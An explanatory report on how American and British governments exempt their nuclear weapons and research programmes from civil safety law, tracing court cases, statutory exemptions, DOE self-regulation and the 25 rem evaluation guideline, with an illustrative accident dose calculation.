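# Imposing civilian safety standards on government weapons and research programmes

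## Why governments exempt their own weapons and research programmes from civil safety law

Safety law for hazardous work, such as running a reactor or handling dangerous microbes, applies to the companies, hospitals and universities that do it. Governments also do hazardous work, above all when they make nuclear weapons, but they have often exempted their own programmes from some or all of that law. Workers at an exempt weapons plant can still breathe in plutonium, and a fire there can still spread it to people living nearby. Governments that exempt themselves have therefore usually tried to replace the missing protection with internal directives, contract terms, in-house inspectors and advisory boards. The American and British nuclear weapons programmes provide the longest record of how well these substitutes work.

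### How a civil regime works, and how a government programme differs

A civil regime is the set of laws, standards and regulators that binds private operators of a particular hazard. In the United States, for example, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a licence for civilian use of nuclear materials and facilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes the standards that licence holders must meet. According to *Governing Legislation*, the NRC's guide to its own statutes, the agency must announce a proposed rule and take comments on it, and in many cases people can ask for a hearing or go to a federal court. Inspectors check the operator's work, and the NRC can penalise an operator who falls short. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a similar cycle of standards, inspections, citations and penalties for ordinary workplace dangers. In both systems, the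 operator doesn't write the rules or decide whether it has met them.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the American nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, pays for what they produce and writes their safety rules. Much of the work is secret. Most of the sites where contractors work are contractor-operated laboratories, meaning that a company or university runs buildings that the government owns. OSHA's *Department of Energy (DOE) and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)* explains that these contractors must draw up a worker safety programme and, with certain exceptions, follow OSHA standards. However, DOE carries out the inspections, issues the compliance orders and imposes the fines, and it can cut the contractor's payments. OSHA has no authority over the contractor's employees, although it may inspect the working conditions of federal staff at the same site.

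Nearly every part of the civil regime has a counterpart inside DOE, and much of the content is identical. But unlike in the civil regime, the department that runs a programme also sets and checks its safety rules, an arrangement usually called self-regulation.

The exemption depends on whom the work is for, so the safety rules can change even when hazards such as coal dust and steam stay the same. At DOE's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, a utility took over a coal-fired power plant from the department and went on selling it power. In 1996 DOE gave up its authority over worker safety there and OSHA's rules took effect, because the plant was now a private business.

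### Where the exemption came from

The American exemption dates from the start of the country's nuclear programme. The stated purposes of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* included controlling scientific and technical information and giving the government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Congress put the Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the whole programme. Because the government owned the reactors and production plants, there were hardly any private nuclear operators to license.

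That changed with the 1954 Act, which made commercial nuclear power possible and required the commission to encourage the new industry and regulate its safety. The NRC's *Our History* says the commission wanted to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold the industry back. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that the commission's rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant siting were too weak.

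Section 110 of the same Act mattered more for weapons. Under this section, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, nobody needs a licence to build or operate a facility "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". It also exempts reactors that the Defense Department acquires for military purposes under presidential authority. A company running a plutonium plant for the government was therefore outside the licensing system from the start.

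By 1974 Congress was no longer willing to accept the conflict of interest on the civil side. Supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies, and President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act that October. The NRC and a new Energy Research and Development Administration opened on 19 January 1975, and the research administration became part of DOE in October 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over civil regulation, which ended the conflict of interest for the electricity industry. The conflict remained for weapons because the research administration, and later DOE, ran the weapons programme and was also responsible for the safety of its plants.

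Congress made a few exceptions. Section 202 of the 1974 Act requires NRC licensing for some government facilities, including demonstration reactors that feed a utility's grid and certain storage facilities for high-level radioactive waste. In 1998 Congress added plants that make mixed plutonium-uranium fuel for commercial reactors, unless their purpose is research or testing, and made these plants subject to the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Several of these facilities are closely connected to the commercial industry, and none makes weapons. The general exemption remains. In October 2026 the NRC proposed widening it so that DOE contractors could use nuclear material in some kinds of training away from federal sites without case-by-case approval, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026).

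Britain's exemption began with Crown immunity, a general doctrine about the state rather than a clause in a nuclear statute. Under this doctrine, an Act of Parliament binds the Crown (in practice, the government and its departments) only if the Act names the Crown or necessarily implies that it is bound. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Crown Application* (2021), a manual for the lawyers who draft government bills, describes this as a presumption about how to read statutes, which Parliament can displace. Courts have been slow to find exceptions on their own. Parliament partly displaced the presumption for workplace safety. Under the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 48* (1974), the duties bind the Crown but the sections on enforcement notices and prosecution do not, although individual officials can still face charges. A minister may also exempt the Crown from the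 duties themselves for "the safety of the State". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that the Defence Secretary rarely uses that power for the armed forces. When the Ministry of Defence breaks the law, the HSE can issue a formal censure in place of a prosecution. American law on weapons sites differs in that it provides for sanctions, at least on paper, but not for an outside regulator.

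### The reasons for exemption and the objection to it

Four reasons come up again and again, and they are not equally good.

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for these exemptions. A civil regulator publishes its rules, takes comments from strangers and may hold hearings, and a weapons laboratory cannot describe its work in that setting. This is a real difficulty, but it affects how an outsider can regulate more than whether one can. In the United States, the laws that open the NRC's records and meetings to the public already make exceptions for national security. A regulator could also use inspectors with security clearances.

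Urgency is another reason for exemption. A government that believes it is in an arms race does not want an outside agency to be able to halt production. But when no outside agency could, the US Department of Energy (DOE) repeatedly put production ahead of safety. LegiStorm's entry for *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994), which summarises testimony by the congressional auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), refers to many examples in DOE's history of safety, health and environmental concerns taking "a backseat to weapons production". DOE officials acknowledged this. This history weakens the argument from urgency, because an operator is least likely to halt its own work when it faces a production deadline.

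Defenders of exemption also point out that some government hazards have no civil equivalent. Companies assemble warheads only as government contractors, so a regulator that has dealt only with commercial plants starts with no standards for the job and no staff who have seen it done. This argument is strong for warhead assembly but weak for much of the rest of a weapons or research estate, because civil inspectors are familiar with reactors, accelerators, solvents and scaffolding. The GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002) reported on trial runs in which the NRC and OSHA simulated regulating DOE facilities. The NRC concluded that few changes would be needed to meet its licensing requirements, and OSHA found about the same level of deficiencies as in private industry. However, the debate then concerned DOE's ten science laboratories, so the findings are limited evidence about the weapons plants.

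Finally, one part of a government does not usually sue another. If a regulator fines a ministry, public money moves from one government account to another, and a prosecution makes the state both prosecutor and defendant. This argument for exemption is much weaker when a contractor runs the site, because a company can pay a fine from its own funds and DOE has the power to make it pay.

The same objection applies to all four reasons, which is that the operator is judging itself. The manager who has to deliver the weapon reports to the same Secretary as the official who decides whether the plant is safe enough. GAO, which had already been criticising DOE's self-regulation for years, called this an inherent conflict of interest. In a 1998 report, it cited the view of an outside committee, set up to advise DOE on external regulation, that self-regulation had failed. A government that owns laboratories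 can also arrange regulation differently. Britain, France, Switzerland and Belgium have contractors running science facilities for the state, and GAO found that essentially none of the four let the sponsoring agency regulate nuclear and worker safety itself.

The objection puts the burden on the department to show that its internal reviewers can block unsafe work. An outside regulator might not always do better, because one with no knowledge of weapons work could miss dangers that the department's own engineers would see.

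### The ideas that recur

Safety standards are broadly either detailed rules, which specify measures such as a certain grade of filter or a given number of exits, or goals, which specify a result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. Detailed rules are easy to inspect against, but they fit familiar designs. Weapons programmes tend to build one-off facilities, which goals suit better. However, goals leave a great deal to the judgement of whoever decides whether they have been met.

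The usual way to show that an activity is safe enough to proceed is a safety case, a documented argument supported by evidence. The US Department of Energy's version for nuclear facilities is the documented safety analysis, which sets out the facility's hazards, the accidents they could cause and the controls that must be in place.

American civil rules cap a worker's radiation dose at 5 rem a year and a member of the public's at 0.1 rem (a chest X-ray gives about 0.01). ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a well-known goal in radiation protection, adds a duty to keep doses below those caps where that is reasonable, taking cost and other risks into account. Britain applies a broader version, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), to risks of every kind. The operator must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

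In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to stop requiring the civil nuclear industry to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). It would rely instead on the dose limits, with stricter precautions as doses approach them. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a rule telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit, WXXI News' *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reported. The change could take effect early in 2027. Critics say ALARA has been useful. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, noted in WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) that average worker doses under ALARA have stayed well below the cap, which is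 itself higher than the 2 rem a year that the international advisory body recommends. Because civil standards can change, anyone who promises that a weapons plant will be as safe as a civil one has to specify which year's civil standard they mean.

The same episode shows the difference between a regulation and a departmental order. A regulation has the force of law, and an American agency normally has to publish a draft and take comments before changing one. The NRC did this for ALARA, and the Department of Energy (DOE) did it in January 2026, when *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) proposed changes to its worker safety regulation. A departmental order is an internal directive that binds the department's staff and reaches contractors through their contracts. The department can rewrite it without consulting anyone. Outsiders may therefore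 have to argue about whether an order's standards are still in force, which they rarely have to do with a published regulation. The American Institute of Physics reported that DOE had changed ALARA in a similar way to the NRC, but with no public rulemaking. Yet in January a DOE spokesperson had told Exchange Monitor, for *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*, that the standards had not been removed or modified.

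Under advisory oversight, an outside body can inspect and recommend but cannot order or forbid. For example, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee DOE's weapons sites, advises the President and the Secretary of Energy. Under external regulation, a body outside the department can set binding conditions on the programme and enforce them, as the NRC does with a power company.

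### The order of the work

A government that wants civil-grade safety in an exempt programme must first find out which civil rules already apply, because exemptions are seldom total. It can then set a standard, decide how facilities will show that they meet it, and make it binding through orders, regulations or contracts. Next, it must choose who checks compliance, and divide the work if civil and military regulators both have a claim to it. The inspectors need access to classified work and a means of enforcement that is effective against a public body. The same steps apply to government AI laboratories, a newer kind of programme. These are bodies that train or modify advanced AI models and that a government owns, runs or directs, including through contractors.

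## Working out which civil safety rules already apply

A weapons plant can be outside nuclear licensing and still need a permit for its waste solvents. Whether a civil rule applies depends on the particular statute and the particular hazard, so somebody has to go through the statutes one at a time. Five questions settle most cases:

1. Does the statute cover government bodies at all?
2. Has the state given up its immunity, and for which penalties?
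3. Does another agency's authority displace the civil regulator?
4. Is there a military or secrecy exemption, who can invoke it, and how long does it last?
5. If a contractor does the work, does it share the government's position?

Most of the American court cases concern pollution. Congress wrote several environmental statutes to apply to federal sites and allowed residents and states to sue under them.

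### Laws that name the government

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) regulates hazardous waste. One section requires every federal department to follow federal, state and local waste rules to the same extent as anyone else. Another exempts activities under the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws would be inconsistent. DOE read this exemption as covering its weapons sites completely. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers RCRA, disagreed.

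The Justice Department sided with the EPA in *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1984). It accepted that DOE could sometimes ignore a particular waste rule, such as when the rule conflicted with the ban on disclosing weapons data, would stop authorised nuclear work, or clashed with an operating need unique to making nuclear materials. But DOE would have to show the conflict case by case. The department also said that a state could not use such a rule to veto a DOE facility.

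A court reached a similar conclusion that year about the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes components for nuclear weapons. Y-12 produced waste containing mercury, chromium, cadmium and PCBs, and some of it was getting into groundwater and streams. Two environmental groups sued, and Tennessee joined them. DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred state regulation, let DOE set its own standards, and required secrecy that RCRA's disclosure rules would breach.

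In *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984), Judge Taylor rejected all three arguments. Y-12 was already subject to state and local rules under other environmental laws, so state regulation could not in itself be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act. DOE's power to set standards was not exclusive. DOE had claimed, but had not shown, that RCRA would force it to reveal nuclear data. The judge wrote that if there was a real conflict, DOE should ask the President for an exemption, which it apparently had not done.

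RCRA therefore applied to Y-12's waste, except for nuclear and radioactive materials. The judge also found that DOE was breaking the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without permits, including through more than 200 pipes into one creek. He imposed no fine or injunction, because the plant was essential to nuclear defence and DOE had agreed to reduce the harm, but he ordered DOE to apply for the missing permits. Permitting took a long time. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Compliance*, a report on Oak Ridge in 1995, recorded that Tennessee had issued a waste permit for production units that September, but five units at Y-12 still had only interim status, a provisional permission to operate while a permit is pending.

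In workplace safety law, by contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 excludes the federal government from its definition of an employer, so federal staff rely on a separate presidential order for protection.

### Immunity and the kinds of penalty it blocks

A government body can be immune from punishment for ignoring a legal duty. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue or fine the US government unless Congress has consented, and courts expect that consent to be explicit.

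Ohio ran into this problem after suing DOE in 1986 over a uranium processing plant at Fernald. DOE admitted that it needed pollution permits. It also accepted that a court could impose "coercive" fines, which pressure an agency to obey an order. But it denied that Ohio could impose "punitive" fines for past violations. The two sides settled nearly everything else and agreed how much DOE would owe if it lost this point.

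The Supreme Court ruled for DOE in *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992, text published by FindLaw). Justice David Souter reasoned that the penalty clauses of RCRA and the Clean Water Act apply to a "person", and that neither Act's general definition of the word includes the United States. Ohio had argued that federal sites would not comply without punitive fines. Souter replied that coercive fines can cost just as much once they start to accrue.

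Justice Byron White, who dissented in part, cited figures showing that federal sites failed to comply with the Clean Water Act twice as often as private industry, and that the Defense and Energy departments' rate of compliance with RCRA was 10 to 15 per cent lower than industry's. Having the same duties as industry had not led federal sites to comply as well, though the figures do not prove that the lack of fines was to blame.

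Congress responded within six months with the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992, which amended RCRA to make federal agencies liable for both punitive and coercive fines and confirmed that the EPA could issue administrative orders to other federal agencies. For waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous, the act delayed some fines for three years and required DOE to draw up treatment plans. Congress did not make the same change to the Clean Water Act, so states still cannot fine DOE for past illegal river pollution, although they can fine it for past illegal waste storage.

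### Authority that displaces the civil regulator

To avoid duplication, section 4(b)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act excludes working conditions for which another federal agency exercises its own statutory authority over safety. An agency that has such authority but does not use it does not displace OSHA. DOE uses its Atomic Energy Act powers over contractors at its weapons sites, so OSHA's rules do not bind them. DOE told OSHA that it was not exercising such authority at its fossil fuel laboratories, its electricity marketing agencies or the national petroleum reserve, so contractors there are regulated by OSHA or a state. Coverage can even vary by building. For example, OSHA has authority over privately run operations in a computing building at Argonne National Laboratory, a DOE science laboratory near Chicago.

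Workers can be left without full protection while authority over a site passes from one regulator to another. Mande (1999), testifying to Congress for OSHA, described buildings at Oak Ridge that DOE had leased to private firms. The firms' employees did not have the full range of DOE protections, and OSHA had not yet formally taken over. OSHA staff who walked through found numerous violations, including two they classed as imminent danger, which DOE made sure were corrected. Mande also acknowledged that OSHA's radiation standard was out of date, and that under a draft agreement DOE would not hand over any building where workers might be exposed to radiation. For that hazard, workers were better protected under DOE than under the civil regulator.

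The Atomic Energy Act displaces the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) for certain types of material. RCRA's definition of solid waste excludes three categories of nuclear material, which together include plutonium, uranium and the radioactive by-products of making or using them. But weapons plants also produce mixed waste, which contains both radioactive material and hazardous chemicals.

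DOE's Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stored material mixed with plutonium that it had once burned. In *Sierra Club v. U.S. Dept. of Energy* (1990), Judge Babcock granted the Sierra Club's request to declare this material hazardous waste. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990) explains that RCRA's rules cover any mixture of hazardous and other waste. The next year the court held that DOE had broken the law by storing mixed residues without a permit and had to get one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1991).

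This did not give states control over the plutonium itself. According to the law firm Honigman, the court in a case about DOE's plant in Paducah, Kentucky, ruled that states could enforce RCRA on the hazardous portion of mixed waste, but that the Atomic Energy Act, which states do not enforce, governed the radioactive portion. A site manager therefore has to satisfy two sets of rules for the same drum of waste. Thompson and Goo (1993) argued in *Mixed Waste* that the two statutes' approaches still fundamentally conflicted despite the agencies' many attempts to reconcile them.

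### Military and secrecy exemptions

Some exemptions are part of a rule's definition, so they apply without anyone invoking them and do not expire. Executive Order 12196, which President Carter issued in 1980, requires federal agencies to run safety programmes for their staff, and OSHA can inspect them. The order excludes military personnel and "uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations". OSHA's regulations interpret this exclusion by comparing the work with private industry. The order does not cover the design of missiles, warships and tanks, nor does it cover field manoeuvres, military flights and the research and testing associated with such operations. It does cover aircraft repair, construction, medical services and office work, even on a military base.

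Under RCRA, only the President can exempt a federal facility, and only after finding that the exemption is in the country's "paramount interest". An exemption lasts at most a year, but the President can renew it by making a new finding. Each January, the President must report to Congress on the past year's exemptions and the reasons for them. A lack of money can justify an exemption only if the President specifically asked Congress for the funds and Congress did not provide them.

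The Clean Water Act contains a similar power, which Trump used in *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026). The determination exempts jet fighter training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from the Act's water pollution requirements, apart from two sections, for one year from 20 April 2026. The Oregon Natural Desert Association, a conservation group, had been suing the Air Force since 2023, alleging that aircraft were releasing flares and chaff, a material that confuses radar, into waterways without a permit. A law professor quoted in OPB's *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert* (2026) said that the exemption made the suit "almost impossible to win". The group dropped it in May 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force's Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon* (2026).

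### The Groom Lake case

One revealing exemption concerns a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51. In 1994 former workers and the widows of two others brought two lawsuits over toxic exposure at the base, where they said the Air Force had burned hazardous waste in the open. Helen Frost's suit accused the Air Force of violating the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), and Stella Kasza's accused the EPA of failing to inspect the base and publish the results.

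Kasza's suit had some success. The EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, after the suit began, and agreed with the Air Force on future compliance work. The trial court dismissed the demand for an inspection because the EPA had already done one. But RCRA also requires the EPA to publish its inspection reports, and the court found no exception for classified information, so the EPA would have to release the reports or get a presidential exemption.

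President Clinton signed an exemption on 29 September 1995, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (1995). It lifted only the waste rules that would require disclosing classified information to unauthorised people, and the rules on handling the waste stayed in force. By contrast, in 1980 President Carter had exempted another federal site, Fort Allen, from RCRA completely.

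Frost's suit failed because of a different kind of secrecy. The Secretary of the Air Force, Sheila Widnall, invoked the state secrets privilege, a judge-made rule that lets the head of a department keep military secrets out of a lawsuit. She listed ten categories of secret, including "security sensitive environmental data". She reasoned that foreign intelligence services analyse air, water and soil, and that the chemicals in a base's waste can reveal what the base is working on, while the absence of a chemical can rule something out. Frost then could not prove that there was hazardous waste at the base, which all her claims required.

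The appeals court upheld both results. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), Judge Rymer wrote that the court had read the Air Force's classified declarations in private and agreed that the very subject of Frost's suit was a state secret. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *High court won't review state secrets privilege Area 51 case*.

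Frost had argued that Congress had already dealt with secrecy by creating the presidential exemption, so the Air Force should not be able to use the privilege instead. Rymer disagreed, because an exemption removes a legal duty, whereas the privilege only keeps evidence out of court. Judge Tashima accepted the outcome but objected to this part of the ruling. He pointed out that a President has to renew an exemption every year and report it to Congress, while any department head can claim the privilege without ever having to renew it or report it to anyone elected. Rymer described the two rules correctly, but Tashima was right that in practice the Air Force could avoid the controls that Congress had placed on secrecy.

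An Associated Press story reposted by CPEO (2003) said that presidents had renewed the exemption every year since 1995. President Bush reported the latest renewal in *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (2004) and added that it did not imply that the law would otherwise require disclosure. Phelan, a freelance reporter, filed the records request *1994-1997 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis* in 2022. It said that no President had published a renewal since 2003 and asked for the old inspection reports. The EPA's final answer was "No Records". Even if the exemption has lapsed, the classification rules and the state secrets privilege still apply.

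The workers never got an official account of what the Air Force had burned, but conditions at the base may have improved. According to The Village Voice's *Alien Toxins*, their lawyer, Jonathan Turley, said his clients had told him that waste disposal there had "dramatically changed" since the EPA gained access. His account is second-hand, but it fits with the inspections, which went ahead despite the secrecy.

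### Whether the contractor shares the exemption

Contractors do not automatically share the government's legal position. RCRA and the Clean Water Act both define "person" to include corporations, so the wording that let DOE avoid Ohio's fines does not by itself protect a company that runs a plant.

In workplace safety, contractors at weapons sites do share the exemption, but only because DOE chooses to regulate them. If DOE stopped, OSHA or a state would normally take over, as OSHA did at the Savannah River power plant.

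The University of California ran Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for DOE. Mande told Congress that OSHA could not have enforced its rules against the university even if DOE had stepped aside, because the university is a state agency and the Act generally does not cover state employers. California's safety agency regulates state employers, but it probably had no authority at a federal laboratory. Repealing DOE's exemption without addressing the university's status could have left the laboratory with no enforceable workplace rules.

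### The British position

Section 48 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 binds the Crown to the Act's duties but exempts it from enforcement notices and prosecution. A ministry must protect its employees, and other people whom its work could endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors can enter its premises and investigate, but they cannot use their power to seize a dangerous object and make it harmless.

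Ministers can exempt the Crown for the safety of the state, and some of the detailed regulations under the Act contain their own exemption powers. Those on hazardous substances, for example, let the Defence Secretary exempt the armed forces by written certificate in the interests of national security. The certificate can have conditions and a time limit. RCRA requires exemptions to expire after a year, but neither the Act nor these regulations do, so Britain relies more on ministers' restraint.

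A private company working on a defence site is an ordinary employer under the Act. It has the same duties as the ministry, and inspectors can serve notices on it and prosecute it.

### A plutonium laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico makes plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. DOE owns the laboratory and a contractor runs it. The answers to the five questions are different for almost every hazard there.

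| Hazard | Who regulates it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Waste solvents and other hazardous chemicals | New Mexico, which can issue permits and fines | RCRA covers federal sites, and the 1992 Act allows punitive fines |
| Chemical waste contaminated with plutonium | New Mexico for the chemical hazard, DOE for the radioactivity | RCRA excludes nuclear material but not the chemicals mixed with it |
| Chemical pollutants in waste water | Civil permit authorities, but without punitive fines against DOE | Congress did not extend the 1992 change to the Clean Water Act |
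| Radioactive particles released into the air | EPA | The Clean Air Act covers radioactive emissions from DOE sites |
| Falls, machinery and chemical exposure among contractor staff | DOE, mostly using OSHA's standards | Section 4(b)(1) displaces OSHA |
| The same dangers among federal staff | OSHA, which can inspect but not fine | Executive Order 12196 |
| Fire, leaks or an accidental chain reaction involving plutonium in use | DOE | The Atomic Energy Act exempts the work from NRC licensing |

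Civil regulators have no authority over work with plutonium at Los Alamos, so DOE has to set the safety rules for it. New Mexico can fine DOE over a badly stored drum of contaminated solvent, but it cannot set safety rules for the sealed glovebox in which workers handle the plutonium. A President could suspend the state's waste rules for a year at a time, and the Energy Secretary could invoke the state secrets privilege if a neighbour sued, but neither step is needed to keep civil regulators out of the plutonium work.

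## Setting the standard and showing that a facility meets it

Where civil safety law does not apply, as with the plutonium gloveboxes at Los Alamos, the department has to decide how safe the work must be. It can copy the civil standard, promise a result at least as good, adapt the civil method or write its own standard. DOE does all four, sometimes in the same building, because they suit different hazards. It then has to show that a facility meets the standard, which is usually harder.

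### Four ways to set a standard

Copying the civil standard word for word costs little and is easy to check. Contractors already know the rules, the department can hire inspectors from industry, and nobody has to argue about whether the government's version is weaker. The US Department of Energy does this for ordinary industrial dangers. Its *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Requirements Table* (2015) tells analysts not to spend effort on hazards that national codes, such as OSHA's regulations, already cover.

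A civil standard covers only hazards found in civil industry. The department must also decide whether to follow later changes to it, such as the NRC's proposal to drop ALARA. And it can abandon a standard it once adopted, as DOE has done with NQA-1, the American nuclear industry's quality-assurance standard.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's current *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026), the ministry must make its own arrangements where safety law does not apply to defence work. These must produce results that are "so far as is reasonably practicable, at least as good as" those that UK legislation requires. If Parliament has disapplied a law and the ministry has written nothing to replace it, staff must follow the intent of the law as if it did apply.

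This approach suits work that the civil rule was not written to cover. A submarine cannot have the fire exits of an office block, but its designers can find other ways to protect the crew. However, somebody has to judge whether the two different sets of precautions are equally good. The words "reasonably practicable" also allow the ministry to fall short of the civil result where matching it would cost far too much.

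A measure accepted as equivalent to a standard can also become less protective over time. DOE's standards and the fire codes call for automatic fire suppression in gloveboxes, but most of those in the Los Alamos plutonium facility have none. In about 2017 managers approved a substitute, which was to evaluate the fire hazards in detail and identify other precautions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for 26 June lists four preventable fires since January 2023, all during work that a fire expert had not adequately evaluated. In three of them the work had changed and nobody had assessed the new hazards. Unlike automatic suppression, the substitute works only if somebody repeats the evaluation when the work changes.

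The Department of Energy (DOE) mostly adapts civil methods for nuclear accidents. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026) explains that one permitted way of modelling a radioactive plume is based on an NRC guide but does not follow it verbatim. Adapting a method keeps the tested science and lets civil experts check the work, but the two regimes can end up using the same number for different purposes.

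Nuclear explosives have no civil equivalent, so the government had to write its own standard. Since 1968 the design criteria for American warheads have included numerical limits on risk. In normal conditions, the chance that a warhead will detonate by accident must be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or plane crash, it must be no more than one in a million. If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. No one can run a billion trials, so the designers have to argue from physics, component tests and computer models that a warhead meets these limits, and few people outside the weapons programme know enough to challenge their argument.

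A department can overestimate how much of its work is unique. At an underground laboratory in Nevada, scientists combine plutonium with high explosives in experiments designed to stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Geological faults run through the tunnels. In 2024 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found that the laboratory's existing and proposed controls did not explicitly account for the shaking and displacement those faults could cause, according to Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026). Austin Powers, an engineer at the Board, worried that an earthquake could topple something onto an exposed experiment and set it off. Although the experiments have no civil counterpart, civil engineers have well-established ways of designing for earthquakes.

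### What 25 rem means in each regime

The figure of 25 rem comes from a civil rule about where to build reactors. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, required companies to assume a major release of radioactive material from the reactor core and calculate the dose to somebody standing for two hours at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the operator controls. The whole-body dose could not exceed 25 rem.

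The commission chose 25 rem as a reference value for judging sites and did not consider it an acceptable dose for the public in an accident. It is 250 times the present annual limit for a member of the public. The commission noted that the figure matched a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose that radiation workers could, on the expert advice of the time, leave out of their exposure records. The reference value still works as a pass mark, because a company that cannot meet it has to change the design, find a larger site or go without a licence.

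DOE applied the idea to its own facilities. Elder, Graf and colleagues, in *A Guide to Radiological Accident Considerations for Siting and Design*, showed analysts how to calculate accident doses at DOE's nonreactor facilities and compare them with a siting guideline. DOE later set an "evaluation guideline" of 25 rem in DOE-STD-3009, its standard for writing a documented safety analysis. An older edition of the standard, reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Appendix A Evaluation Guideline*, applies the guideline to a hypothetical person who spends two hours at the site boundary.

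DOE assumes much the same person and two-hour exposure as the civil rule, but uses the result differently. The analyst first calculates an "unmitigated" dose, which assumes that fans, filters and sprinklers do not work and that nobody steps in to stop the accident. If the dose is above 25 rem, which DOE calls the "bright line", the facility needs safety-class controls, the grade of equipment and procedures that DOE relies on to protect the public. Between 5 and 25 rem, DOE recommends that analysts consider safety-class controls and explain any decision to do without them. The analyst then calculates a "mitigated" dose with the controls working, to show that they bring the dose below 25 rem.

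Workers elsewhere on the site have less protection. The threshold for them is 100 rem at 100 metres from the release, and it triggers a lower grade of control called safety-significant. In June 2026 DOE confirmed that a calculated dose of between 25 and 100 rem to such a worker does not by itself require safety-significant controls.

Because 25 rem is a guideline rather than a limit, DOE can accept the remaining risk and let work go ahead at a facility whose mitigated dose is higher. In *Receipt and Repackaging of Large Amounts of Heat Source Plutonium* (2022), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told the Energy Secretary that planned work at Los Alamos with this highly radioactive material, which powers spacecraft, exceeded the guideline even with controls. According to the Board (2025), DOE headquarters formally accepted the risk and expected the laboratory to check more closely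 for combustible material while the work went on.

This flexibility can be defended because the calculations are deliberately pessimistic, and closing the country's only working plutonium plant to avoid an unlikely accident might not be worth it. But the department that accepts the risk also wants the work done.

### Calculating the dose

The calculation has two parts. The source term is the amount of breathable radioactive material that escapes from the building, and the dose depends on how much of it a person inhales:

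Source term = material at risk × damage ratio × airborne release fraction × respirable fraction × leak path factor

Dose = source term × atmospheric dispersion × breathing rate × dose coefficient

Suppose a fire breaks out in a building that holds 100 kg of plutonium dissolved in acid. The inputs below are illustrative and do not describe a real facility.

| Factor | What it measures | Illustrative value |
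|---|---|---|
| Material at risk | Plutonium that the accident could affect | 100,000 g |
| Damage ratio | Share of it that the fire actually reaches | 1 |
| Airborne release fraction | Share of that which gets into the air | 0.002 |
| Respirable fraction | Share of the airborne particles small enough to breathe in | 1 |
| Leak path factor | Share of those that escape from the building | 1 without controls |
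| Atmospheric dispersion | Concentration at the boundary for each gram released per second | 0.0001 s/m³ |
| Breathing rate | Air that a person inhales | 0.00033 m³/s |
| Dose coefficient | Dose from each gram inhaled, added up over later decades | 10 million rem/g |

Without controls, the source term is 100,000 × 1 × 0.002 × 1 × 1, or 200 g. The person at the boundary inhales 6.6 millionths of a gram of plutonium (200 g × 0.0001 × 0.00033). At 10 million rem per gram, the dose is 66 rem, which is above the guideline, so the building needs safety-class controls.

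Suppose the walls and doors keep in 70 per cent of the airborne plutonium. The leak path factor falls to 0.3, the source term to 60 g and the dose to about 20 rem, so the building meets the guideline. But if a door that the analyst assumed was shut is open and the factor is really 0.4, the dose is about 26 rem and the building fails, even though the plutonium, the fire and the weather are the same.

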